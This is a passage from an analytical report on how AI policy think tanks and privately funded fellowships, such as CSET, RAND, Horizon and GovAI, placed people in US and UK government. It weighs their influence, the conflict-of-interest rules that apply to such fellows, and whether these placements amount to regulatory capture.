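The replies show that some fellows worked on AI policy, but not what difference they made. Heinrich's office could truthfully say that the senator decides policy even if the fellow wrote the first draft of every AI bill. Young's reply is the most useful for counting placements because it suggests that his fellow should hardly count as AI staff. Photographs also show at least two fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, at a closed Senate meeting on AI that September. The fellows had access to the discussion, but the photographs can't show whether anyone took their advice.

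The GAIN AI Act is the most tempting case to credit to a placement. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters raising concerns about NVIDIA's relationship with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

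The lack of a response is not evidence either way, since offices ignore reporters for many reasons. The bill's subject is also weak evidence of the fellow's influence. Some supporters of export controls worry about catastrophic AI risks and others about China's armed forces, and Banks could have shared the second concern without a fellow's influence. The fellow could have written the bill, checked its technical definitions or spent the year on something else.

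Senators added the bill to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025. Even if the fellow wrote every word, they could be credited only with a serious proposal. That proposal could still matter if it makes chipmakers more cautious or provides wording for a later bill.

Horizon's own profiles of its fellows are better evidence than anything about Banks. According to the Examiner, one profile described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". Another fellow, at BIS, studied how export controls might reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The profiles are specific about the fellows' work, although "supporting" could mean either arguing for export controls or helping the committee with work it had already planned.

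Outsiders will struggle to learn more because the Freedom of Information Act, which produced the papers on Buchanan's hiring, doesn't apply to Congress. A researcher would need the office to release its drafts, or a former colleague to say who wrote them. Horizon could help by asking host offices after each fellowship which texts the fellow drafted.

### Britain's AI taskforce and security institute

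In Britain, people from AI policy groups helped staff a new public body. Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

GovAI has well-documented ties to AISI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, helped found GovAI. GovAI wrote in its report for 2025 that some of that year's fellows and visiting scholars had gone on to AISI. GovAI also lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes AISI.

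But these appointments can't explain why the institute exists. Leung left OpenAI for a taskforce that was already running, and the alumni who joined in 2025 arrived after the government had made the main decisions about the institute. Sunak had taken a strong personal interest in AI safety, and ChatGPT had made AI an urgent issue for most governments, so Britain would probably have created a similar body without GovAI's alumni.

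They may well have influenced what it did next. A chief technology officer can help decide which dangers to test for and how, so Leung probably has more say over AISI's work than a Senate fellow has over a bill. Politico claimed in 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Because that claim is about who held the jobs, a researcher who wanted to test their influence would have to pick a decision, such as the choice to examine whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and find out who proposed it.

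In 2025, GovAI researchers proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI development, guided by broad principles. If a British government adopted that design, a researcher could compare the texts and check whether anyone on loan from GovAI had worked on both. GovAI's annual report describes research, secondments and a London event where Leung and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, both spoke, but it does not trace a British policy decision to any of these.

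Few people can test advanced AI and also want to work in government. If GovAI had not existed, AISI might have hired some of the same people from universities or companies. It might also have hired others with different views about which risks matter most, and in that case GovAI's alumni could have made the biggest difference. No public evidence shows whom AISI would have hired.

### The cases compared

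| Case | Idea published first? | Alumnus in a relevant post? | Documented link? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET and the 2022 chip controls | Yes, but the rule differed from Matheny's proposal | Yes, several | Press accounts of Buchanan's role; no public drafts | Some controls, yes; the timing and details are unclear |
| RAND and the 2023 AI order | Partly; the order left out licensing | None known | Yes: Matheny's remark and RAND's acknowledgement | An order, yes; the reporting rules are unclear |
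| CSET and cloud access | No for identity checks; yes for remote access, which CSET advised against restricting | Yes, by May 2024 | None | Yes |
| Horizon and the GAIN AI Act | Not applicable; Horizon takes no positions | Yes, but the fellow's role is unknown | None | Unclear |
| GovAI and AISI | No particular decision to compare | Yes, several | None for a particular decision | The institute, yes; its choice of work is unclear |

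Documents and participants support the claim that RAND contributed to the AI order. The claim that CSET alumni shaped the chip controls rests on their jobs, CSET's earlier publications and press descriptions of Buchanan's role. This claim is plausible, especially because Khan wrote about chip controls before joining the NSC, but nobody has published the drafts that would show what he or the others contributed.

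The remaining claims rest on timing. Weinstein worked at Commerce while it was considering cloud access, a Horizon fellow worked for Banks in the period before the GAIN AI Act, and GovAI alumni worked at AISI while Britain developed its approach to AI. Documents confirm that they held these jobs, but no public document or participant credits any of them with a particular decision.

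## Is it a conflict of interest when a donor pays for government staff?

It can be, but American law rarely treats it as one. The main federal rules cover the finances of officials and their employers, but not those of the donors who fund an employer. The criminal rules on conflicts and outside pay do not apply to congressional staff. The best-known dispute is about fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service placed in Congress. No public evidence shows that any of them changed a bill to suit a donor, but an outside tie is a conflict of interest if it could bias official work, or reasonably seem to.

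### What Politico reported

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described Coefficient Giving as a funder with ties to leading AI companies that was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Coefficient Giving's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

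Several fellows worked in Senate offices involved in drafting AI law. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at two congressional committees and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

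Politico also traced the funder's ties to two companies that such laws would affect. In 2016 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. A year later Coefficient Giving made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. In 2023 Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, the funder's senior programme officer for AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive and then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

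Not all of these ties are financial. Mike Levine, the funder's spokesperson, pointed out that the grant gave the funder no share in OpenAI, and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did have a financial interest in Anthropic, and he promised to put any return into his philanthropic work. That answers the suggestion that he wanted to enrich himself, but the interest remains because his philanthropy would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

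### Stretton's objection: fellows and their funder's issues

Tim Stretton ran congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has specific policy interests, and should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

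Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policy goals. He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Levine said the funder played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were running the programme as its consultants. He also denied that money motivated the funder or the groups it supported.

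Stretton was wrong to say that the industry was inserting the fellows, since a philanthropic funder was paying for them. But his rule would still apply, because Coefficient Giving had policy interests in AI and wrote on its website that fellows would be "drafting legislation". In a document last updated in August 2022, it also wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It welcomed ideological diversity in the same document and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. The document therefore doesn't contradict Zwetsloot outright, but it does suggest that the funder hoped some fellows would share its concerns.

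Licensing was the critics' main example of how a backer might gain. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden those firms and give smaller rivals an advantage. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed them.

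A fellow who wanted to protect Moskovitz's investment would therefore have had trouble knowing which side to take. That is a good reason to doubt that the fellows were serving that investment, but the conflict remains, because an official who owns shares in a company normally has to stay out of decisions that could affect their value in either direction.

### Skaggs's objection: hidden donors

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, which reviewed allegations against House members and staff. He thought paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to the funder, to effective altruism or to AI companies, and he called for full disclosure. He compared it, hypothetically, to the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC using a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional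 offices.

Levine stressed that Horizon was separate from Coefficient Giving. He and Zwetsloot also pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS fund technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan had always been to create an independent nonprofit with several funders. The host offices that replied mostly said that senators and senior staff remained in charge, which addresses accusations of undue influence but not of secrecy.

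Horizon listed its fellows' posts and backgrounds on its own website, where Politico found them. Its funding was less transparent. Levine would not say how much the funder had spent on fellows since its first grant of almost $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's funding still came from it. Skaggs was right that outsiders could not tell how far Horizon depended on one donor. His comparison with AIPAC is also a fair way to judge the arrangement separately from the cause, since anyone who would object to AIPAC doing this needs a reason to accept it for AI.

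### Who pays for Horizon now?

The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to call the programme partisan. But this doesn't resolve Stretton's concern, since a donor with an interest in AI law could benefit from help in either party. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum, and a person close to Horizon added that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

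Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that Horizon refuses donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. According to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), Horizon also takes no government or corporate money. These rules would exclude a gift from Anthropic, but not one from an investor in Anthropic who attached no policy aim.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024.

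| Source of the grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna | $11.8 million | 39% |
| Charities that run donor-advised funds, such as National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable | $17.7 million | 59% |
| All others | $0.6 million | 2% |

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives money to the charity and later recommends where it should go. The tax filings list the charity instead of the donor. In 2024, about 97% of the recorded grants to Horizon came from charities that manage these accounts, and none came from Good Ventures.

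These figures could mean that Horizon found many new donors with no tie to Moskovitz, which would make it much more independent than it was in 2022. They could also mean that some of the same people gave by another route. The filings don't show which explanation is right, but a list of Horizon's largest donors, with amounts, would.

### The rules for fellows in federal agencies

An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a nonprofit pay someone to work in a federal agency. According to GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, one of the nonprofit's main functions must be providing professional services, such as advice, research or education, to governments or to universities concerned with public management.

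The agency can make an agreement with the home employer about who supervises the work, according to the section on incoming staff in GovInfo. In a dispute, that agreement could be useful evidence of whether the agency alone directs the fellow.

People on these assignments must follow most of the same ethics rules as other federal employees. The strictest is section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208). It bars executive branch employees from working on a matter that they know would affect their own financial interests or those of certain others, including a spouse and any organisation that employs them. The rule covers contracts, grants and regulations aimed at a particular industry, but not broad policies that affect many different groups. An agency can waive the rule if the interest is too small to affect the person's work.

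Section 209 (18 U.S.C. 209) generally bars executive branch employees from accepting a salary, or an addition to their salary, from anyone other than the government for doing their government job. IPA assignees are an exception in practice. The act applies section 209 to them, but it was written on the assumption that their home employer would go on paying them, so their normal pay is lawful. A bonus from a donor for taking a particular post would not have the same protection.

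The impartiality rule (5 CFR 2635.502) keeps officials out of specific matters involving a recent employer, but rarely out of general policy. It also covers other personal and professional ties if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's fairness.

For example, suppose a nonprofit lends an engineer to the Commerce Department. The nonprofit's largest donor owns part of an AI company, but the engineer has no shares in it.

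- **A grant to the nonprofit:** She must stay out of the decision, because the nonprofit still employs her.
- **A contract with the donor's company:** Section 208 does not stop her from working on it, because the donor is not her employer. An ethics official could still remove her under the impartiality rule.
- **A testing rule for all large AI developers:** She can normally help to write it, even if the donor has campaigned for one.

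But if she used to work for the AI company and kept her shares, Section 208 would bar her from working on the contract. It would probably bar her from working on the testing rule too, since only a few companies develop the largest models.

### The rules for fellows in Congress

Politico wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows who work on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner repeated the claim. The statute doesn't support this for the offices of senators, representatives or committees. It allows assignments to a "federal agency", which the text on GovInfo defines to include executive agencies, the courts and a few bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office.

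The Office of Personnel Management can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the list, but a senator's office has little in common with the Congressional Budget Office. The act's general provisions, published on GovInfo, also require the head of an agency to arrange each assignment, and a senator does not head an agency.

The error matters because sections 208 and 209 apply to IPA assignees but not to fellows in Congress, who are covered by the rules of the chamber they work in. The House allows outside sponsors to pay fellows if the programme is mainly meant to educate them. Under its ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit their sponsor, except through what the fellow learns.

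The Senate relies more on reporting. If someone paid by an outside source works in an office for more than four weeks, the supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who is paying and how much. Anyone in this position who works full time for more than 90 days in a year must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

The House guidance is close to the rule that Stretton wanted, but it refers to the interests of the organization that pays the fellow. Horizon itself would gain little from an AI licensing law, so a fellow could draft one without breaking the rule unless the House Ethics Committee also considered the interests of Horizon's donors. Similarly, a Senate supervisor could comply by naming Horizon without mentioning Moskovitz.

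### Money, policy goals and shared beliefs

Critics of Horizon often combine three complaints: that its donors have a financial interest in AI law, that the donors have policy goals, and that the fellows share the donors' outlook. Conflict-of-interest rules apply very differently to these three complaints.

| Interest | Example | Fellow in an agency on an IPA assignment | Fellow in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
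| Financial: the fellow's own | Shares in a former employer | Must stay out of matters that affect the shares | House and Senate rules limit the use of a post for private gain |
| Financial: the home employer's | A government grant to the nonprofit | Must stay out | The House bars work that benefits the payer; the Senate requires a report |
| Financial: a donor's | Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | Rarely covered | Rarely covered |
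| Policy goals | A nonprofit or donor that wants AI licensing | Not covered for general policy | The House guidance might cover the payer's goals |
| Shared outlook | A belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | Not covered | Not covered |

The financial complaint against Horizon is the easiest to define, and it falls in the largest gap in the rules. Moskovitz financed a funder that financed the fellows' employer. That distance weakens his influence over any one fellow, who may never have met him and could not count on a reward for helping Anthropic. But the rules don't account for the strength of a donor's influence, and they treat someone who supplies nearly all of a nonprofit's money much the same as someone who gives $5,000.

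The complaint about policy goals is harder to turn into a rule. Coefficient Giving wants governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and has spent heavily on that goal with no obvious prospect of profit. Stretton would keep fellows away from a funder's issues even if the funder had no financial stake. This is somewhat logical, since a donor with a cause can want a particular law as much as a company does. But almost everyone who pays for technology fellows does so because they care about technology policy.

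A shared outlook is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense. Senators choose staff partly for their views, and a fellow who worried about AI before hearing of Horizon has no outside tie that the rules could remove. The evidence that Horizon's fellows share one outlook is also weak. In *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, an online discussion among people worried about AI, the complaint was that many Horizon people do not share that worry and that some fellows work against efforts to reduce the risk.

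This evidence is anecdotal. One participant had spoken to a single fellow a couple of years earlier, and the author added that others reported different experiences with a minority of Horizon's people. Even so, a programme that selected only believers would be unlikely to attract this complaint. Whether many like-minded officials can capture an agency is a separate question.

### Are other fellowships any different?

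Levine and Zwetsloot were right that Congress had privately paid staff before Horizon. The AAAS programme is decades older, and scientific societies sponsor many of its congressional fellows. A chemical society may pay for a chemist whose host office deals with chemical safety. TechCongress also uses private money. Stretton's rule would limit what all of these fellows can do.

Some AAAS fellows had a more direct conflict than Horizon's did. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. AAAS was an intermediary between the companies and the fellows, much as Horizon was between Coefficient Giving and Horizon's fellows. But the AAAS donors included companies that an AI law would regulate, while Horizon's main donor was an investor in one. The existence of these programmes is a good answer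 to anyone who singles out Horizon, but a poor one to Stretton, who could reasonably object to all of them.

Federal law has been stricter when a company lends its own employee. In 2002 Congress let private companies assign staff to federal agencies and keep paying them, but it applied sections 208 and 209 to those employees, as the text on GovInfo shows. An employee on loan from a chipmaker would have had to stay out of a decision on that chipmaker's contract, but a fellow from a nonprofit that depended on the chipmaker's largest shareholder could have worked on it unless an ethics official intervened.

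### What could reduce the conflict?

Disclosure, which Skaggs wanted, is the easiest remedy. Senate supervisors already report who pays a fellow, so the Senate could also require them to name the payer's main donors, and then publish the reports. A senator who knew about a conflict could discount the fellow's advice or ask someone else, though the conflict would remain. Some donors would give less if they were named. A donor's reputation might also hurt fellows, even those who disagreed with the donor.

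Stretton's remedy amounts to recusal, and how much it would limit fellows' work depends on how widely Congress or an agency applied it. If fellows had to avoid every issue a donor had a policy interest in, a Horizon fellow with expertise in AI could do almost no AI work, and the host office would have little reason to take one. A narrower rule would keep fellows out of matters that name a donor or a company in which a major donor has a large stake. The engineer at the Commerce Department could then work on the testing rule but not on the contract.

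The narrower rule looks sensible for agencies, which handle contracts and investigations. It would achieve less in Congress, where most bills name no company. It would also depend on disclosure, because fellows can't avoid work involving a donor's investments unless they know who the donor is. Even moderate rules can put off good candidates. The Congressional Research Service quotes a Senate committee's 1977 warning that overly strict rules make it harder for government to attract and keep able people.

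Under pooled funding, several donors would pay into one fund, and a body that none of them controlled would choose the fellows. No fellow would then owe a post to a particular donor. Some donors might give less because they would have less control, and all of them would have to trust whoever ran the fund.

Pooling would also fail if one donor dominated the fund or if the donors all wanted the same thing. Good Ventures supplied 39% of Horizon's recorded grants over three years, enough that its departure would be a serious threat to Horizon. The companies that funded the AAAS fellows also pooled their money, but they shared an interest in how Congress regulates AI.

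The most complete remedy is for government to pay for the posts itself, and Zwetsloot agrees in principle. At Horizon's 2023 base pay of $105,000, one fellow in each of the 15 congressional offices that the Washington Examiner counted would cost only about $1.6 million a year before benefits. It would be harder to persuade offices with fixed budgets to spend that money on a technologist instead of another caseworker or press officer, and to get technical people through government hiring.

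Congress could instead pay for experts shared by all its members. The Office of Technology Assessment provided such experts until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Will (2026) reported in November, in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, that members had introduced another bill to revive the office. Donors could still fund some of its staff, however. The IPA's list of eligible agencies still includes the office, so nonprofits could lend it employees and keep paying them unless Congress changed the list.

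## Can placements amount to capture, and by whom?

Placements could amount to capture, but nobody has shown that any AI policy placement has done so. Capture is a lasting shift in a public body's decisions toward an outside group's interests or outlook and away from the public's. Unlike a conflict of interest, capture requires the decisions themselves to change. Some critics blame a network of donors, others blame AI companies, and others think government captures the think tanks.

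### Where the idea comes from

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They often prefer protection from new rivals to a cash subsidy, which newcomers would share. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new major airline start since 1938. He also described how Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that it never uses the phrase.

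Stigler worked out the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask for three things before calling a policy captured:

- **A public interest**, defined clearly enough that evidence or argument could prove the definition wrong.
- **A shift** in policy away from that interest and toward the group's.
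- **Intent and action** by the group, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about industries, but they accept that other groups can capture policy, such as activists who value safety more than the public does. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced it entirely, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it should. Capture is "corrosive" when an industry gets rules weakened instead of getting rules that keep rivals out.

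They admit that their standard will miss some real cases but think false accusations are more common. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new railway commission would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have long quoted it as evidence of capture. But the letter shows only what one interested observer expected, and an alumni count has the same weakness.

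Officials can also come to share a group's outlook without any bribe or job offer. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture and argues that officials more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle. In 2010 an official from one of the established bank regulators told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the official for a member of the new consumer protection team.

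Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where the subject is technical, the agency has little capacity, and the outside group has prestige and an apparent social purpose. AI policy fits that description well, whether the outside group is a company or a think tank. Rules on outside pay do little about cultural capture, since it doesn't require paying anyone. But Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. He conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), saying that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause.

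### The standard applied to the chip controls

The October 2022 controls on chip exports to China are a good test because several former CSET staff held relevant posts while the government prepared them.

A critic who alleges capture must first define the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one way is to look at what Congress has written into law. Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports largely to protect national security, and a limit on chips with military uses seems to fit that purpose. The critic could instead define the public interest by total costs and benefits, and argue that lost sales and faster Chinese chip development outweigh any gain in security. Either definition is acceptable if the critic uses it consistently.

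The critic would then have to show that policy moved away from that interest. The controls moved policy toward what CSET's researchers had recommended, but this is not enough, because the recommendation may have been good for the public. Under the security definition, the critic would have to show that the controls made the country less safe. Under the definition based on costs, the critic would need to estimate how American sales and Chinese chipmaking would have fared without the controls.

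Finally, the critic must show that an outside group sought the shift and helped cause it. CSET published its arguments, which is evidence that it wanted to change policy. But no public draft shows what its alumni contributed, and other officials had their own reasons for wanting controls. The case against the funder, Coefficient Giving, is weaker still. It wrote that it often could not tell which AI policies would help, so it is hard to show that it paid for people in order to get this policy.

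The public evidence therefore doesn't establish capture at the second or third step, though it doesn't rule it out. The missing drafts could show that an alumnus pushed a particular limit through against the advice of other experts, which would support the critic's case at the third step but not the second.

### A donor network that narrows the agenda

In Politico's 2023 investigation, critics mainly objected to the harms the network left out. Deborah Raji feared that attention to extinction and similar dangers would steer lawmakers away from harms AI already causes, including bias, misinformation, and damage to copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction".

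Venkatasubramanian's argument depends on Congress having little time. He said many people in Washington expect it to act on AI once and then move on. If so, a fellow who persuades a senator to spend a month on AI-designed weapons has probably left a month less for biased hiring software, even if the fellow never opposes or mentions a rule on such software. Venkatasubramanian also thought lawmakers might not notice, because they would hear similar advice from several organisations without knowing they shared a funder.

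The organisations denied narrowing the debate. A RAND spokesperson said analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET's spokesperson said the centre chose its own research projects and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. Coefficient Giving's spokesperson said many of the groups it funded did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

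There is some evidence that the network affected what lawmakers worried about. After Jeff Alstott of RAND and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". But Alstott was a witness rather than a placement, and a think tank doesn't need alumni in Congress to send a witness there.

There is less evidence that other subjects lost out. President Biden's order of October 2023, to which RAND contributed, also had sections on privacy, civil rights and workers. People with Venkatasubramanian's priorities had influence in the White House too, since he had co-written its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* the year before. Congress may have been different, because senators have small staffs. A researcher could test this by comparing how often offices held hearings or drafted bills on present harms before and after a fellow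 arrived, and doing the same for similar offices without a fellow.

Even a clear fall would not settle whether this was capture. Moving some of Congress's attention to the danger from advanced AI serves the public if the technology has a serious chance of killing millions of people, but wastes Congress's limited time if that chance is negligible. The charge of capture therefore depends on an estimate of the risk, which the two sides already dispute.

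Whether placements amount to capture also depends on the donors' sincerity. Carpenter and Moss write that, to count as capture, a group must "actively and knowingly" push policy away from the public interest. Someone who funds fellows because they believe AI may cause a catastrophe is trying to change policy, but not knowingly against the public interest. On a strict reading, that isn't capture, even if the donor is badly mistaken. But the donor's good faith wouldn't reduce any harm to the public, so critics can reasonably call the influence excessive even if "capture" is the wrong word.

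### Companies as the beneficiaries

Other critics say AI companies are the ones who gain, in one version because safety rules protect the leading companies, much as the aviation board protected the established airlines. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs a market with few competitors unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) combines this argument with the complaint about donors, reporting that allies of the company back groups that warn about AI.

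A licensing law would come closest to what Stigler described, because a newcomer would need permission to compete. But Biden's order left licensing out, and Congress has not passed a licensing law. The order's reporting rules covered only models above a high computing threshold, so a start-up with a smaller model had nothing to report. Such a rule does little to keep small rivals out, though it might discourage one about to cross the threshold. Companies can also gain by getting rules weakened or blocked, and people from groups that want stricter rules are unlikely to help with that.

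The other part of this charge is that people who move from a think tank to government and then to an AI company may have favoured the company while in office, in the hope of a job. Three people from CSET's early years show how different these later moves can be.

| Person | Role at CSET | Government post | Later roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | National Security Council, 2021–2025 | Head of national security policy at Anthropic; visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution |
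| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | White House, 2021–2025, including as special adviser on AI | Assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | White House, 2021–2022 | President of RAND; a trustee at Anthropic from September 2023 |

Chhabra fits the charge of capture best. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls, and USCC's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) confirms that he went from CSET to the National Security Council and then to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025, urging it to keep the chip controls, the Washington Examiner reported.

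But Anthropic may have hired Chhabra because he already agreed with it and knew the subject. CSET researchers were arguing for chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and Chhabra joined the White House in the year the company was founded. The study of patent examiners shows that a future job can affect decisions, since examiners granted more patents to the companies that later hired them. Those examiners ruled on one company's application at a time, though, whereas the chip controls affected a whole industry and cost Nvidia and AMD sales. A change in Chhabra's advice after he began talking to Anthropic about a job would be better evidence of capture.

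Buchanan's career doesn't fit the pattern. Short biographies from the Berkman Klein Center and the Knight First Amendment Institute, both titled *Ben Buchanan*, show him returning to university teaching after the White House. They list no job at an AI company, though biographies this short often leave out consulting.

Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help govern the company, in September 2023. Around that time, RAND was advising the White House on the AI order, whose reporting rules would cover Anthropic. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the role for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". That rules out an obvious financial motive, but not the loyalty that Kwak describes. Matheny had left government by then, so a count of placements would miss the overlap. He was no longer among the members named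 when Richard Fontaine joined, according to *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*.

Fontaine runs CNAS and sits on Anthropic's council of national security advisers (Intelligence Community News, *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*). In August 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Cuéllar had been president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, until July (The Next Web, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

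Ties also run in the other direction. Joel Meyer, an Anthropic executive who previously set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force while working there, is on CSET's advisory board. So is Alan Estevez, the former head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, who now advises the law firm Covington and other companies on subjects that include export controls. Advisory board seats put company staff, former regulators and researchers in the same circle, which is one of the conditions for cultural capture, but they don't prove control over research.

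AI companies can also recruit from government without help from AI think tanks. Anthropic named 11 former senators and senior officials to its advisory council when it set the council up (Anthropic, 2025). The company later hired James Baker, who had led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for ten years, according to Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026). (He is not the Jamie Baker who helped to found CSET.) It also put a policy official from President Trump's first term on its board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. Think tanks may make such recruiting easier by training people in AI policy before they take office.

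### Think tanks that want to please

Influence can also run from government to think tanks. A researcher who hopes for a job in the next administration has reason not to annoy the people who might hire them. Levinson (2021) uses archives in *Think Tanks and American Interventionism* to show that presidents can encourage this. In 1970 President Nixon's aide Charles Colson chose the American Enterprise Institute, then a minor think tank, to help defeat a Senate proposal to end the Vietnam War. After the proposal failed, Colson coordinated a campaign to raise a $25 million endowment for the institute. Levinson argues that such partnerships bring think tanks money, information and jobs, and that over the decades they have favoured groups that support military action.

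The foreign policy survey reprinted by the Libertarian Institute offers some related evidence, as it found think tank staff more hawkish than professors. For the survey, Max Abrahms and Richard Hanania emailed 868 professors of international relations at American research universities and 823 foreign policy specialists at 20 think tanks, including RAND, CNAS and Brookings, between October 2018 and January 2019. They used a standard set of questions about military force to measure how hawkish each person was, a trait they called "militant internationalism".

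Think tank employees were 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish than professors. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average think tank employee was more hawkish than about 68% of professors. The gap shrank to 0.27 standard deviations once the researchers accounted for political ideology. It could still be large on particular questions. For example, 36% of think tank employees would support a possible war with Iran, compared with 14% of professors.

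Abrahms and Hanania also found links between hawkishness and closeness to power. Professors who had worked for the federal government were more than half a standard deviation more hawkish than those who had not. Think tank employees nearer to Capitol Hill were also more hawkish. A comparison of whole think tanks showed a similar pattern, but it could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers suggest that hawks seek out jobs near power, and other survey answers fit that explanation, though people could also adopt hawkish views to get ahead. Think tank employees rated the importance of influencing policy at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for professors. Younger employees were also no less hawkish than older ones, though one would expect them to be if people gradually adjusted their views to suit an employer or a president. The survey gives little support to a third possibility, raised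 by UnHerd, that people near power know more about real threats, because people who called themselves experts on China or East Asia were no more hawkish about those places than their colleagues.

The survey has important limits as evidence for this charge. Respondents took it only once, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind, and it can't rule out that think tanks prefer to hire hawks. Only 71 respondents had worked for the federal government. RAND's staff were less hawkish than most think tank employees but more hawkish than professors. The survey didn't cover AI, and a hawkish answer isn't necessarily one the government wanted.

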